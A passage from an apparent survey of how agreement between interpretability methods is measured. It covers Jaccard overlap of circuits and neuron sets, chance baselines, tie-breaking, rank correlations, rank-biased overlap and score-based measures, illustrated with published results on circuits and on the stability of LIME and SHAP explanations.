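Sheng and Fu show how much a tie-breaking rule can contribute to reported agreement. They took a proof model with 1,024 attention heads and compared a dense version with a sparse one, in which training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero. They scored each head by how many of the circuit's connections pass through it, then compared the top ten heads from each version.

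Scores that are counts often tie. When Sheng and Fu broke ties by head number, the average J was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. When they kept the same circuits and scores but broke ties at random, it fell to 0.028, or about half a head. For a second set of examples, in which the models had narrowly missed the right answer, J fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

A significance test didn't detect the problem. Sheng and Fu compared the original overlap of 0.666 with random draws from the 31 heads that had appeared in at least one top-ten set. The draws averaged 0.199, and fewer than one in a thousand matched the observed value. The overlap looked very unlikely to be due to chance because random draws don't reproduce an arbitrary order that both sets share.

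They also tried scores with no ties at the cutoff. They adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights, summed the scores for each head, and again compared the top ten heads. The average J over nine tasks was 0.00585, against 0.00534 for random heads. This means the two versions shared one head on one task and none on the other eight, since two sets of ten that share one head have a J of 1/19, and 1/19 divided by nine is 0.00585. This experiment used models from a different training run, so it doesn't replace the result of 0.028, but it doesn't support the 0.666 either.

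Sheng and Fu's other main comparison used groups of connections, which they formed by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by the role of those components in simpler proofs. Its J of 0.163 hardly exceeds the score-weighted baseline of 0.155 described earlier. That near-random result doesn't extend to every pair of models:

| Dense model compared with | J | Score-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|
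| 25% sparse | .287 | .215 |
| 50% sparse | .326 | .186 |
| 75% sparse | .163 | .155 |
| 90% sparse | .167 | .109 |

The 75 per cent and 90 per cent models have nearly the same J, but only the 90 per cent model's J is clearly above its baseline. The 75 per cent model, which Sheng and Fu had chosen in advance for detailed study, has the smallest margin over its baseline.

### A pass mark for stability

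Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average J exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their experiment, GPT-2 small on SVA, meets this criterion.

This pass mark of 0.8 is much stricter for small circuits. If two circuits have k connections each and differ in only one, their J is (k − 1) / (k + 1). Two circuits of seven connections that differ in one therefore fail, with a J of 0.75, while two circuits of 1,000 connections can differ in about 110 and still pass.

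The pass mark can also be too lenient when there are few items to choose from. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, changing only the random seed, and compared the top ten groups of connections. J was between 0.78 and 0.80, close to the pass mark, for both the dense and the 75 per cent sparse model. But random selections from the available groups would have averaged about 0.61 for the dense model and between 0.75 and 0.77 for the sparse one. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.45 for the dense model and only about 0.13 for the sparse one.

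A baseline that high implies that the top ten included most of the groups. Two random sets of ten would have an average J of 0.83 if drawn from the same 11 groups and 0.72 if drawn from the same 12. The sparse model's circuits may still be repeatable, since the order of the groups agreed far better than chance between extractions. Overlap between the top-ten sets can't show this because chance alone already makes it so high.

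Méloux and colleagues meant their threshold for whole circuits, which draw on tens of thousands of connections, so chance overlap is negligible. It can't be applied to a short list of groups without a baseline for chance overlap.

### Sets of neurons

Studies that prune or edit a model often select a much larger share of it. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a language model's weight matrices using integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and a consensus attribution method that combines the other two rankings. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. LRP passes credit for an output back through the network one layer at a time.

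With 30 per cent of rows selected, the average J between these methods was between 0.63 and 0.68 in the two models tested, well above the chance level of 0.18. However, two of the three pairs compare the consensus ranking with one of the rankings used to produce it, which inflates the average. The J between LRP and integrated gradients is probably lower than the average.

The selected fraction matters more for sets of neurons than for circuits. After correction for chance, a Jaccard index (J) of 0.6 becomes 0.55 if each method selects 20 per cent of rows, but 0.40 if each selects 50 per cent.

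Eswar and colleagues also compared each method with itself, by calculating scores from 8 text samples and again from 128. They then set to zero the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked least important and measured the model's perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. A good ranking should leave perplexity low. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Method | J between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removing the "least important" rows |
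|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | .981 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | .934 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | .756 | 98 |
| LRP | .635 | 830 |

The two methods with the most repeatable selections ruined the model, while the other two did far less damage. A method can therefore have a high J between its runs even if it consistently picks the wrong rows.

### Components or connections

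Two circuits can contain the same components (nodes) but share no connections (edges). For example, if one circuit connects A to C and B to D, and another connects A to D and B to C, J is 1 for nodes and 0 for edges.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit that could do IOI with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits answered every prompt correctly. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289. They shared only 96 connections (J = 0.041), but their components overlapped much more.

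Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. A circuit with over a thousand connections is likely to touch most of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. If two unrelated circuits each touched 80 per cent of the components, their J for components would average about 0.67. For connections, unrelated circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 and have a J of 0.019. The two circuits share twice as many connections as that, despite the penalty, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

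The penalty also means that the experiment shows how different two working circuits can be, but not how different the results of two ordinary searches will be. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches without the penalty, and the resulting circuits averaged 987 connections. Only 20 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and 6,560 appeared in at least one. Twenty unrelated selections of that size would cover about 15,000 connections, and almost certainly no connection would appear in all 20, so the searches were returning to the same parts of the network. Chen and colleagues nevertheless interpret the small common set as evidence against a shared core.

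The level of detail also affects tests of whether a circuit works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared a test that kept only the selected connections with a looser one that kept every outgoing connection from any component where a selected connection starts. The looser test leaves much more of the model running, and it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

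### Why overlap and function can differ

J counts every connection equally, but some connections matter far more than others. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 small that form a single path from the input to the output. With only these connections, the model answered 86.7 per cent of IOI prompts correctly. Removing any one of them from the complete model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. J between the complete model and the model without two of them is 0.9999, even though removing them takes the model from perfect accuracy to failing on most prompts.

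A circuit can include most of the right connections and still lack the few that complete a path, which helps explain how some of the EAP circuits that Hanna and colleagues tested could fail despite overlapping heavily with reference circuits.

Conversely, circuits or sets of rows that overlap little can have similar effects. The two IOI circuits with a J of 0.041 were equally accurate. In the Greater-Than comparison by Méloux and colleagues, the circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared only three, but their error rates were 20 and 19 per cent. Eswar and colleagues found that LRP and integrated gradients shared only a small fraction of their top rows for refusing harmful requests, yet removing either method's rows made the model refuse.

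Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits work the same way, since different computations can give the same answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this more directly. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with tokens sampled by their natural frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models, for a total of 75.

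The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the model seems to handle both kinds of token similarly. Connections found only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with tokens from other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. When the researchers swapped internal signals between rare and common tokens, the model's behaviour did not change. Circuits also differed between repeated extractions within a single band, so part of the apparent difference between bands was noise.

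Some of the difference in structure may also come from circuit size. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, which lowers the highest J they can reach with the other circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their extraction method removing connections one at a time. If the model has two routes to the same result, the method can discard either, and a small difference in the input can change which one it keeps. Chen and colleagues found that the same method, ACDC, produced different circuits when they changed only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer. That order is arbitrary, like the numbering Sheng and Fu used to break ties.

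This negative result is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct interventions confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own frequency band when it was as small as about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They could have missed smaller differences, as well as differences within a component or between token positions.

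## Comparing whole rankings instead of selected sets

Overlap measures need a cutoff because they compare sets. Comparing the order of all the items avoids the cutoff, but it counts the least important items as much as the most important ones. Measures that give the top ranks more weight correct this, but they have a parameter that controls the weighting, so the researcher still has to choose a depth.

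### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau checks, for every pair of items, whether both methods put the pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.5 means that the methods order 75 per cent of pairs the same way. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each item's two ranks:

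ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the eight-token example, method A's order is a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h and method B's is b, a, e, c, d, f, g, h. Three of the 28 pairs (a and b, c and e, d and e) are in opposite orders, so tau is (25 − 3)/28, or 0.79. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. Both values match the impression that the methods largely agree, whereas the Jaccard index J ranged from 0 to 1 depending on k.

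On long lists, the unimportant items dominate. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, and only 9,945 of them, or 2 per cent, include a top-ten item. Two extreme cases show the effect:

| Rankings of 1,000 items | Top-10 overlap | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top ten in the same order, the rest in unrelated orders | 1 | .02 | .03 |
| Same order throughout, except that one method puts the other's top ten last | 0 | .96 | .94 |

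Tau has a standard deviation of about 0.02 between unrelated rankings of this length, so the perfect agreement in the first row would be hard to tell from chance. Most attribution methods score most items near zero, where small errors can determine the order.

Rank correlation can equal the agreement measured with a cutoff in the middle of the list. For the normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.8 discussed earlier, tau is 0.59. The chance-corrected overlap when each method selects half the items is the same, because both equal (2/π) arcsin 0.8.

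### Attention weights and attribution methods

In 2019, Jain and Wallace used tau to argue that attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each token, don't explain the model's predictions. Neely, Schouten and colleagues extended their own earlier paper on this argument in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. The two SHAP versions are Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

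They explained 500 inputs from each of five datasets, using three training runs of DistilBERT and three of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. The table gives the mean tau for some of the pairs on SST-2 (sentiment of single sentences) and SNLI (whether one sentence implies another):

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI |
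|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | .14 | .14 | .13 | .22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | .29 | .15 | .50 | .27 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | .05 | .10 | .87 | .25 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | .50 | .39 | .97 | .65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | .04 | .09 | .81 | .22 |

Attention correlated weakly with every other method, and on DistilBERT nearly all the other methods also correlated weakly with each other. The only pairs with a mean tau above 0.3 were ones where one method builds on the other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both estimate Shapley values, reached only 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets.

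On this basis, Neely and colleagues argue that if established methods don't correlate with one another, it makes little sense to reject attention for failing to correlate with them. They also repeat their earlier argument that several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, when two words together create a contradiction between sentences, even human annotators may not know which word to rank higher.

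Their remaining objection is that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. They show heatmaps for a sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial. The methods highlight roughly the same words, but the average tau is only 0.01. Random differences in the order of unimportant words can't fully explain this. The sentence has 13 words and punctuation marks, so if two methods agreed on the top three in order and ranked the rest at random, tau would average about 0.4. The methods must also have differed on the important words, or tended to rank the unimportant ones in opposite orders.

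Two other results suggest that much of the disagreement on DistilBERT was real. Unimportant words should affect the correlation more in long texts, but correlations for IMDb film reviews, which ran up to 240 tokens, weren't consistently lower than those for the single sentences of SST-2. Neely and colleagues also got similar results with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, so the order of tokens that score near zero has little effect on it.

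Jain and Wallace suggested comparing only the top k tokens to reduce noise. Neely and colleagues reply that k is hard to choose systematically across models and datasets, and that attempts to do so have had mixed results.

### Distances between top-k lists

A researcher can also cut the list and still use the order of what remains. The difficulty is that each top-k list will usually contain items missing from the other, and tau and rho need the same items in both. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, solved this problem for search engines, whose first pages of results rarely contain the same links. Their version of Kendall's measure counts disagreements over every pair of items that appear in at least one list:

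- If both items are in both lists, the pair costs 0 when the order is the same and 1 when it is reversed.
- If both are in one list and only one is in the other, the missing item must rank lower in that other list. The pair costs 0 if this matches the order in the first list and 1 if it doesn't.
- If each list contains a different one of the two items, the lists must disagree about the order, and the pair costs 1.
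- If both are in one list and neither is in the other, nobody can tell how the other method ordered them. The researcher sets a penalty between 0 and 1.

Fagin and colleagues call a penalty of 0 optimistic and a penalty of 1/2 neutral. The neutral version equals the average distance over all possible orders of the missing items.

They also adapted Spearman's footrule, which sums the absolute differences between each item's two ranks. An item missing from a top-k list gets rank k + 1 in that list. On complete rankings, the footrule equals the number of items that appear in only one of the two top-k sets, summed over every possible k. This is because an item whose ranks differ by three, for example, appears in only one of the sets at exactly three values of k.

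Their third measure averages the overlap fractions at every depth from 1 to k. Researchers call this average overlap, and Fagin and colleagues subtract it from one to get a distance. Items ranked higher carry more weight because they count at more depths. With k = 5, an item that both methods rank first contributes 46 per cent of the maximum score, and one that both rank fifth contributes 4 per cent.

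The table shows these measures for the eight-token example, with the penalty set to 0. It reports the two distances as similarities, each equal to 1 minus the ratio of the distance to its value for lists with nothing in common.

| k | Jaccard index | Kendall similarity | Footrule similarity | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | .75 | .67 | .50 |
| 3 | .50 | .78 | .67 | .56 |
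| 4 | .60 | .81 | .70 | .60 |
| 5 | 1 | .88 | .80 | .68 |
| 8 | 1 | .95 | .92 | .80 |

From k = 2 onwards, the three ranked measures rise gradually while J moves up and down. The swap of a and b at k = 2 also affects the ranked measures but not J. Fagin and colleagues wanted a list and its exact reverse to score about halfway between identical and disjoint lists, and the Kendall version with a penalty of 0 nearly meets that goal.

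However, part of the rise with k is due to chance. Fagin and colleagues assumed a very large pool of items, such as the web, where two lists can easily have nothing in common. Two complete rankings of the same eight tokens share every token, so their Kendall similarity would average 0.78 even if they were unrelated. The chance level of average overlap is (k + 1)/(2n), which is 0.56 for the complete lists.

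### Rank-biased overlap

Average overlap still stops at a fixed k. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, wanted a measure that would emphasize high ranks, allow for items missing from one list, and behave consistently as the lists got longer. Their measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), is a weighted average of the overlap fraction o at every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × o(d), with d running from 1 to infinity.

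The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the weights shrink. If a reader starts at the top of both lists and continues past each item with probability p, the chance of stopping at depth d is (1 − p)pᵈ⁻¹, and RBO is the expected overlap fraction at the stopping depth. RBO therefore averages over many values of k, with a mean depth of 1/(1 − p), instead of using a single k as a top-k comparison does.

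In the eight-token example, the overlap fractions are 0, 1, 0.67 and 0.75 at the first four depths and 1 from then on. Agreement is complete below the last rank because both lists then contain every token. At p = 0.5, the shortfall is 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 × 0.33 + 0.125 × 0.25), or 0.56, so RBO is 0.44. Other values of p give:

| p | Mean depth | Weight of first rank | Weight of top three ranks | RBO, eight tokens | RBO of unrelated rankings, eight tokens |
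|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 2 | 69% | 95% | .44 | .25 |
| .7 | 3.3 | 52% | 84% | .63 | .39 |
| .9 | 10 | 26% | 52% | .85 | .71 |

RBO changes smoothly with p, without the jumps seen with k. But it still varies widely here, and reporting only 0.44 would give a very different impression from reporting only 0.85. The chance level also depends on p. For complete rankings of n items it is (1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p)), so an RBO of 0.7 between eight-token rankings at p = 0.9 is no better than chance. With 1,000 items, the chance level at the same p is only 0.01.

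Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, used RBO to compare SHAP TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, with TreeInterpreter, which follows the single path that an input takes through each decision tree. They applied both methods to a random forest that predicts how long database queries take. The median RBO was 0.77 over all features, 0.65 over the top five and 0.61 over the top three. The cutoff therefore affected measured agreement, even though RBO doesn't require one.

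Sharma and colleagues don't state p, but they may have weighted the depths equally, because 0.61 is the average overlap of two three-feature lists that share only their top feature, (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3. They conclude that the methods share only one of the top three features in more than half of cases. This doesn't follow, because listing the same features in a different order can also lower the score. The lists x, y, z and z, x, y contain the same three features, but their average overlap is (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 0.5.

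Sharma and colleagues also changed one system setting at a time and checked whether each method attributed the largest change to that setting. TreeInterpreter did so 82 per cent of the time and SHAP 61 per cent. When the setting only had to be among the top three features, the figures were 97 and 86 per cent, so the gap between the methods also depended on the cutoff.

### Ties and lists of different lengths

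Ties affect rankings as well as sets. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found ties in 77 per cent of the systems entered in a series of web search competitions, and about a quarter of the documents were tied with another. If a researcher breaks ties by document number, tied documents appear in the same order in both rankings, which inflates RBO. The same problem arose with Sheng and Fu's numbered attention heads.

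Corsi and Urbano describe three alternatives for handling ties. Webber and colleagues treated tied items as sharing the highest rank in their group, so they all enter the comparison together. Corsi and Urbano add two versions. One averages over every possible order of the tied items and is for comparing a ranking with a reference. The other corrects for the information lost to ties and is for comparing two rankings when neither is a reference. Kendall's tau has the same two versions, tau-a and tau-b. For Spearman's rho, tied items usually receive the average of the ranks they occupy.

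Methods G and H from the earlier example show how much this can matter. Each gives one feature a positive score and the other seven zero, but the positively scored feature is different for each method.

| Treatment of the seven tied features | RBO, p = .5 | RBO, p = .9 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest position first | .31 | .78 |
| Average over all orders | .17 | .69 |
| All share second rank | .50 | .90 |
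| Chance level without ties | .25 | .71 |

The two methods fall below the chance level only with averaging. When the tied features share second rank, both lists contain everything from depth 2 onwards, so RBO equals p. Tau-b and rho are both −0.14, which correctly indicates no agreement.

RBO can compare lists of different lengths, and an item missing from one list counts as a mismatch. If the lists are cut off early, the score depends on the unseen ranks. Webber and colleagues provide lower and upper bounds and an estimate between them. Researchers usually report the estimate, but the bounds can be far apart. Two identical top-three lists have an RBO between 0.52 and 1 at p = 0.9, depending on whether the unseen ranks match.

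### How the measure changes the verdict on LIME

Researchers often want to use a similarity score to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an explanation method is stable. They then need a second cutoff, the similarity below which an explanation counts as changed.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) replaced a few words in a text with near-synonyms, kept the model's prediction the same, and measured how much LIME's ranking of words changed. They chose RBO because it emphasizes the top of the ranking and allows for missing words and lists of unequal length. They also credited it with using feature weights, but those weights come from ranks, so RBO ignores whether one word outranks another by a narrow or wide margin. They set p by deciding how much of the weight should fall on the top two, three or five words, depending on the dataset, so in effect they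 chose a k and converted it into p.

Burger and colleagues also measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text stays the same. By default, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of the text. When they used between 1,000 and 7,000 copies, similarity to the default explanation averaged 82 per cent for short tweets, 84 per cent for descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5 per cent for film reviews. A threshold of 80 per cent would therefore count many explanations as changed even when the text is the same.

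In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) tested nine similarity measures, each with thresholds of 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent similarity. For each combination, they tried to change LIME's explanations of how DistilBERT classified 50 tweets and 50 symptom descriptions. The search replaced one word at a time, choosing the substitute that lowered similarity most, until similarity fell below the threshold or the search reached its limit.

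Some of the measures weight each word by its score in the original explanation, following Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, who objected that tau and the footrule treat changes at the top and bottom alike. The table shows the percentage of symptom descriptions for which the search succeeded:

| Measure | 30% threshold | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
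| Jaccard | 6 | 52 | 98 | 100 |
| Footrule | 18 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| Footrule, weighted by score | 4 | 28 | 60 | 94 |
| RBO, p = .5 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| RBO, p = .7 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| RBO, p = .9 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Jaccard, weighted by score | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |

At a threshold of 50 per cent, LIME looks unstable on 98 per cent of texts under the Jaccard index and on 8 per cent under RBO with p = 0.9. Moving the threshold from 30 to 50 per cent under the Jaccard index has a slightly larger effect than switching measures, raising the rate from 6 to 98 per cent. The pattern is similar for the tweets.

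The result for "Kendall's tau" probably doesn't apply to the standard Kendall's tau, because the formula that Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. This is the complement of the "rank agreement" that Krishna and colleagues used, and a single new word at the top can shift every other word out of position. In one example, the original explanation begins heartburn, eat, vomit, choking, feel, lot, and the altered one begins heartburn, choking, puked, eat, like, pain. The "Kendall" similarity for the full lists is 0.10, while the other measures range from 0.48 to 0.90. For the first six words of each list, the Kendall distance of Fagin and colleagues with a penalty of 0 gives a similarity of 0.67.

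RBO with p = 0.5 has identical success rates at thresholds of 50 and 60 per cent because no score can fall between 0.5 and 0.69. If the same word comes first in both explanations, the overlap fraction at depth d is at least 1/d, and RBO is at least 0.69. If different words come first, the overlap at depth 1 is zero, and RBO can't exceed 0.5. Both thresholds therefore test only whether the top word changed, as a hard cutoff at k = 1 would.

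The Jaccard rates are high partly because the test replaces words, and a replaced word can't match its substitute, however close their meanings. But replacement can't explain the rates fully. In the successful cases at the 50 per cent threshold, the search had replaced about 17 per cent of the words, which alone would lower J only to about 0.83/1.17, or 0.71. Burger and colleagues attribute much of the excess sensitivity to LIME's own random variation. Running LIME twice on each unaltered text and applying all nine measures would test this and show what threshold each measure needs.

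Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, recalculated the same results, giving replaced words partial credit based on how similar their replacements were in meaning. For symptom descriptions at the 50 per cent threshold, the success rate fell from 98 to 8 per cent for Jaccard and from 92 to zero for the footrule, but stayed at 24 per cent for RBO with p = 0.5.

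This suggests that most of the apparent instability under Jaccard and the footrule came from counting synonyms as different words. The size of the drop is less certain because Burger and colleagues rescored only the attacks that had succeeded under the original measures, so the rates could only fall. A new search aimed at the adjusted measures might have found other successful attacks. Their similarity scores also come from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so even unrelated words can receive some credit.

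The two papers also give different formulas for RBO. The 2024 version includes a term for the ranks below the end of the list, so identical lists score 1. The 2025 version omits this term, so two identical lists of 11 words would score 0.69 at p = 0.9. Both papers report the same original success rates, so at least one formula presumably differs from the code that produced those rates.

The search method also affects the success rate. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, replaced the word-by-word search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones. For symptom descriptions at the 50 per cent threshold, the success rate rose from 22 to 50 per cent under RBO with p = 0.5 and from 4 to 30 per cent under the Jaccard index weighted by score. Under the ordinary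 Jaccard index, it was already near its maximum and barely changed.

Burger and Walter tested only about twenty texts per dataset, so some of the increase may be chance. Even so, a low success rate can result from a weak search rather than a stable explanation.

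## Measures that use score sizes, near misses or every cutoff

Rankings treat a small difference between two scores the same as a large one. To avoid this without going back to a single cutoff, researchers can compare the scores themselves, give credit for near misses, or average agreement over many cutoffs. These measures make agreement depend less on one value of k, but each adds choices of its own.

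### Comparing the scores themselves

Cosine similarity treats each method's list of scores as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows. For scores aᵢ and bᵢ,

cos = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 when the arrows point in opposite directions. The weighted Jaccard index compares the scores item by item:

weighted J = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ).

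If every score is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary Jaccard index J, because the minimum is 1 only for items in both sets and the maximum is 1 for items in either.

The weighted Jaccard index and cosine similarity don't depend on k. In the eight-token example, adding up the smaller of each token's two scores gives 0.96 and adding up the larger gives 1.04, so the weighted Jaccard index is 0.96/1.04, or 0.92. The cosine similarity is 0.997.

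If two methods give the same item a large score, measures that use score sizes can be high even when the methods disagree about every other item. Suppose one method scores three items .9, .1 and 0, and another scores them .9, 0 and .1. The cosine similarity is .81/.82, or 0.99, and the weighted Jaccard index is .9/1.1, or 0.82. The top-two sets share only one of three items, so J is 0.33. Without the first item, both the cosine similarity and the weighted Jaccard index would be 0. Someone who only needs the main reason for a prediction can accept 0.82 as a fair summary, but if a lender has to give an applicant two reasons, the second would depend on the method.

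Graded measures also have a chance level. If a researcher shuffles method B's scores among the eight tokens, the cosine similarity with method A still averages 0.59 and the weighted Jaccard index about 0.4. Cosine similarity can't be negative when all the scores are positive, so a value of 0.6 may show little agreement beyond chance.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, object that ordinary distances between score lists treat all features as equally important. They compare a SHAP explanation with the explanations for slightly noisier versions of the same data. To calculate their index, they multiply the change in each feature's score by 1/rank, using its rank in the original explanation, and add up the results. They then divide this total by the sum of the original scores, weighted the same way, and subtract the result from 1. With 20 features, the top five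 get 63.5 per cent of the weight, compared with 25 per cent if all features were weighted equally.

However, large scores already dominate a comparison of score sizes, and rank weights increase their influence. For the three-item example, this index gives 0.91, while the same formula with equal weights gives 0.80. The result also depends on which explanation is treated as the original. Methods C and D from the earlier example, which rank eight items identically, get 0.44 if C is the original and 0.13 if D is. That is reasonable for a test with noisy data, where one explanation comes first, but not for comparing two different methods, since neither is the original.

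### Scale and sign

Before calculating a weighted Jaccard index, the researcher has to put both methods on the same scale. If one method's scores are exactly twice the other's, the index is only 0.5. There are several common ways to rescale, and they give different answers for methods C and D:

| Scaling | Weighted Jaccard index | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's scores add up to 1 | .52 | .82 |
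| Each method's highest score is 1 | .40 | .82 |
| Each method's scores run from 0 to 1 | .44 | .84 |

Multiplying a method's scores by a positive constant doesn't affect cosine similarity, but subtracting a constant does, as the last row shows. The rankings are identical, but no row reaches 1 because graded measures count a difference in the spread of scores as disagreement. That makes them a poor choice here for a researcher who cares only about which items matter most.

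Signs have an even larger effect. Methods E and F scored one word −0.50 and +0.45, respectively, and their other scores were mostly similar in size. Their cosine similarity is −0.48 with signed scores and 0.998 with absolute values. The weighted Jaccard index doesn't work with negative scores, because the sum in the denominator can be zero or negative. The index is 0.90 with absolute values, 0.33 if the researcher discards negative scores, and 0.19 if the researcher treats positive and negative influence as separate items, so that a word can match only when both methods give it the same sign.

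### Credit for near misses

Kamath and colleagues count a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel anywhere in a small window around it, so that a shift of one pixel is not a complete miss. They tested integrated gradients on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), comparing the top 100 pixels before and after an attack on the explanation. The ordinary overlap fraction was near 40 per cent. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, agreement rose above 90 per cent on both datasets. They conclude that the attack mostly moved importance by short distances.

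The window also makes chance matches much more common. An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), and each window covers up to nine. If a map's top 100 pixels formed an evenly spaced 10 by 10 grid, their windows could cover the whole image, and the map would agree perfectly with any other map. For 100 pixels scattered at random, the window raises the chance level from 0.13 to about 0.69.

After correction for chance, agreement would still rise from about 0.31 to at least 0.68, so the window seems to capture real agreement. But the digits lie mostly within the central 20 by 20 pixels. If both selections were random within that area, chance agreement would be about 0.91, roughly what Kamath and colleagues report. That baseline may be too high, since real top pixels tend to cluster, so their windows overlap and cover less of the image. Comparing each map with the map for a different digit would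 give a better baseline.

The results for ImageNet photographs show how much clustering matters. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to the images and used windows of 7 by 7 pixels. For integrated gradients on an ordinarily trained network, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.71, but for layer-wise relevance propagation it rose only from 0.10 to 0.25. If k was 1,000, as in their other ImageNet tests, scattered pixels would score about 0.62 by chance, far above 0.25. The lower score is most likely because the top pixels were clustered.

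They also tried choosing top pixels that were outside one another's windows, which raised the score for layer-wise relevance propagation from 0.25 to 0.75. Part of the increase comes from the windows covering more of the image when the pixels are spread out. The windows around 1,000 such pixels would cover between about a third and 95 per cent of the image.

Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window never lowers the score. A wide enough window makes any two maps agree, so the width, like k, is another setting that a researcher can choose.

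Their other approach has a more stable baseline. They replaced each pixel's score with the average over its window, then calculated the rank correlation between the smoothed maps. The expected correlation between unrelated maps stays at zero after smoothing, although chance correlations vary more widely around zero because neighbouring pixels become more alike. For integrated gradients, smoothing raised the correlation on all four datasets they tested, which is better evidence that the attack caused local shifts.

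Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a change, and report that 70 per cent of the answers supported their measure over ordinary overlap. However, they counted an answer as support if the participant found the maps the same, preferred the altered map, or found the maps dissimilar but relevant to the image. The 70 per cent could therefore include answers from people who saw a difference between maps that the measure rated as similar.

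### Areas under agreement curves

An agreement curve plots agreement against the cutoff, and the area under it is the average agreement across cutoffs. When the curve plots the overlap fraction at every k from 1 to n, this average is the average overlap described earlier. Rank-biased overlap is a similar average that gives more weight to small k.

The weighted Jaccard index is also an average of J over cutoffs, but it uses value thresholds and gives more weight to thresholds that select more items. At a threshold t, each method selects the items that score above t. As t rises from zero, an item stays in both sets until t reaches its lower score, and in at least one set until t reaches its higher score. Adding up the shared items over all thresholds therefore gives Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ), and adding up the items in either set gives Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ). The index is the first sum divided by the second.

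This explains the score of 0.82 in the three-item example. For thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, both methods select only the first item, so J is 1. J is 0.33 only for thresholds below 0.1.

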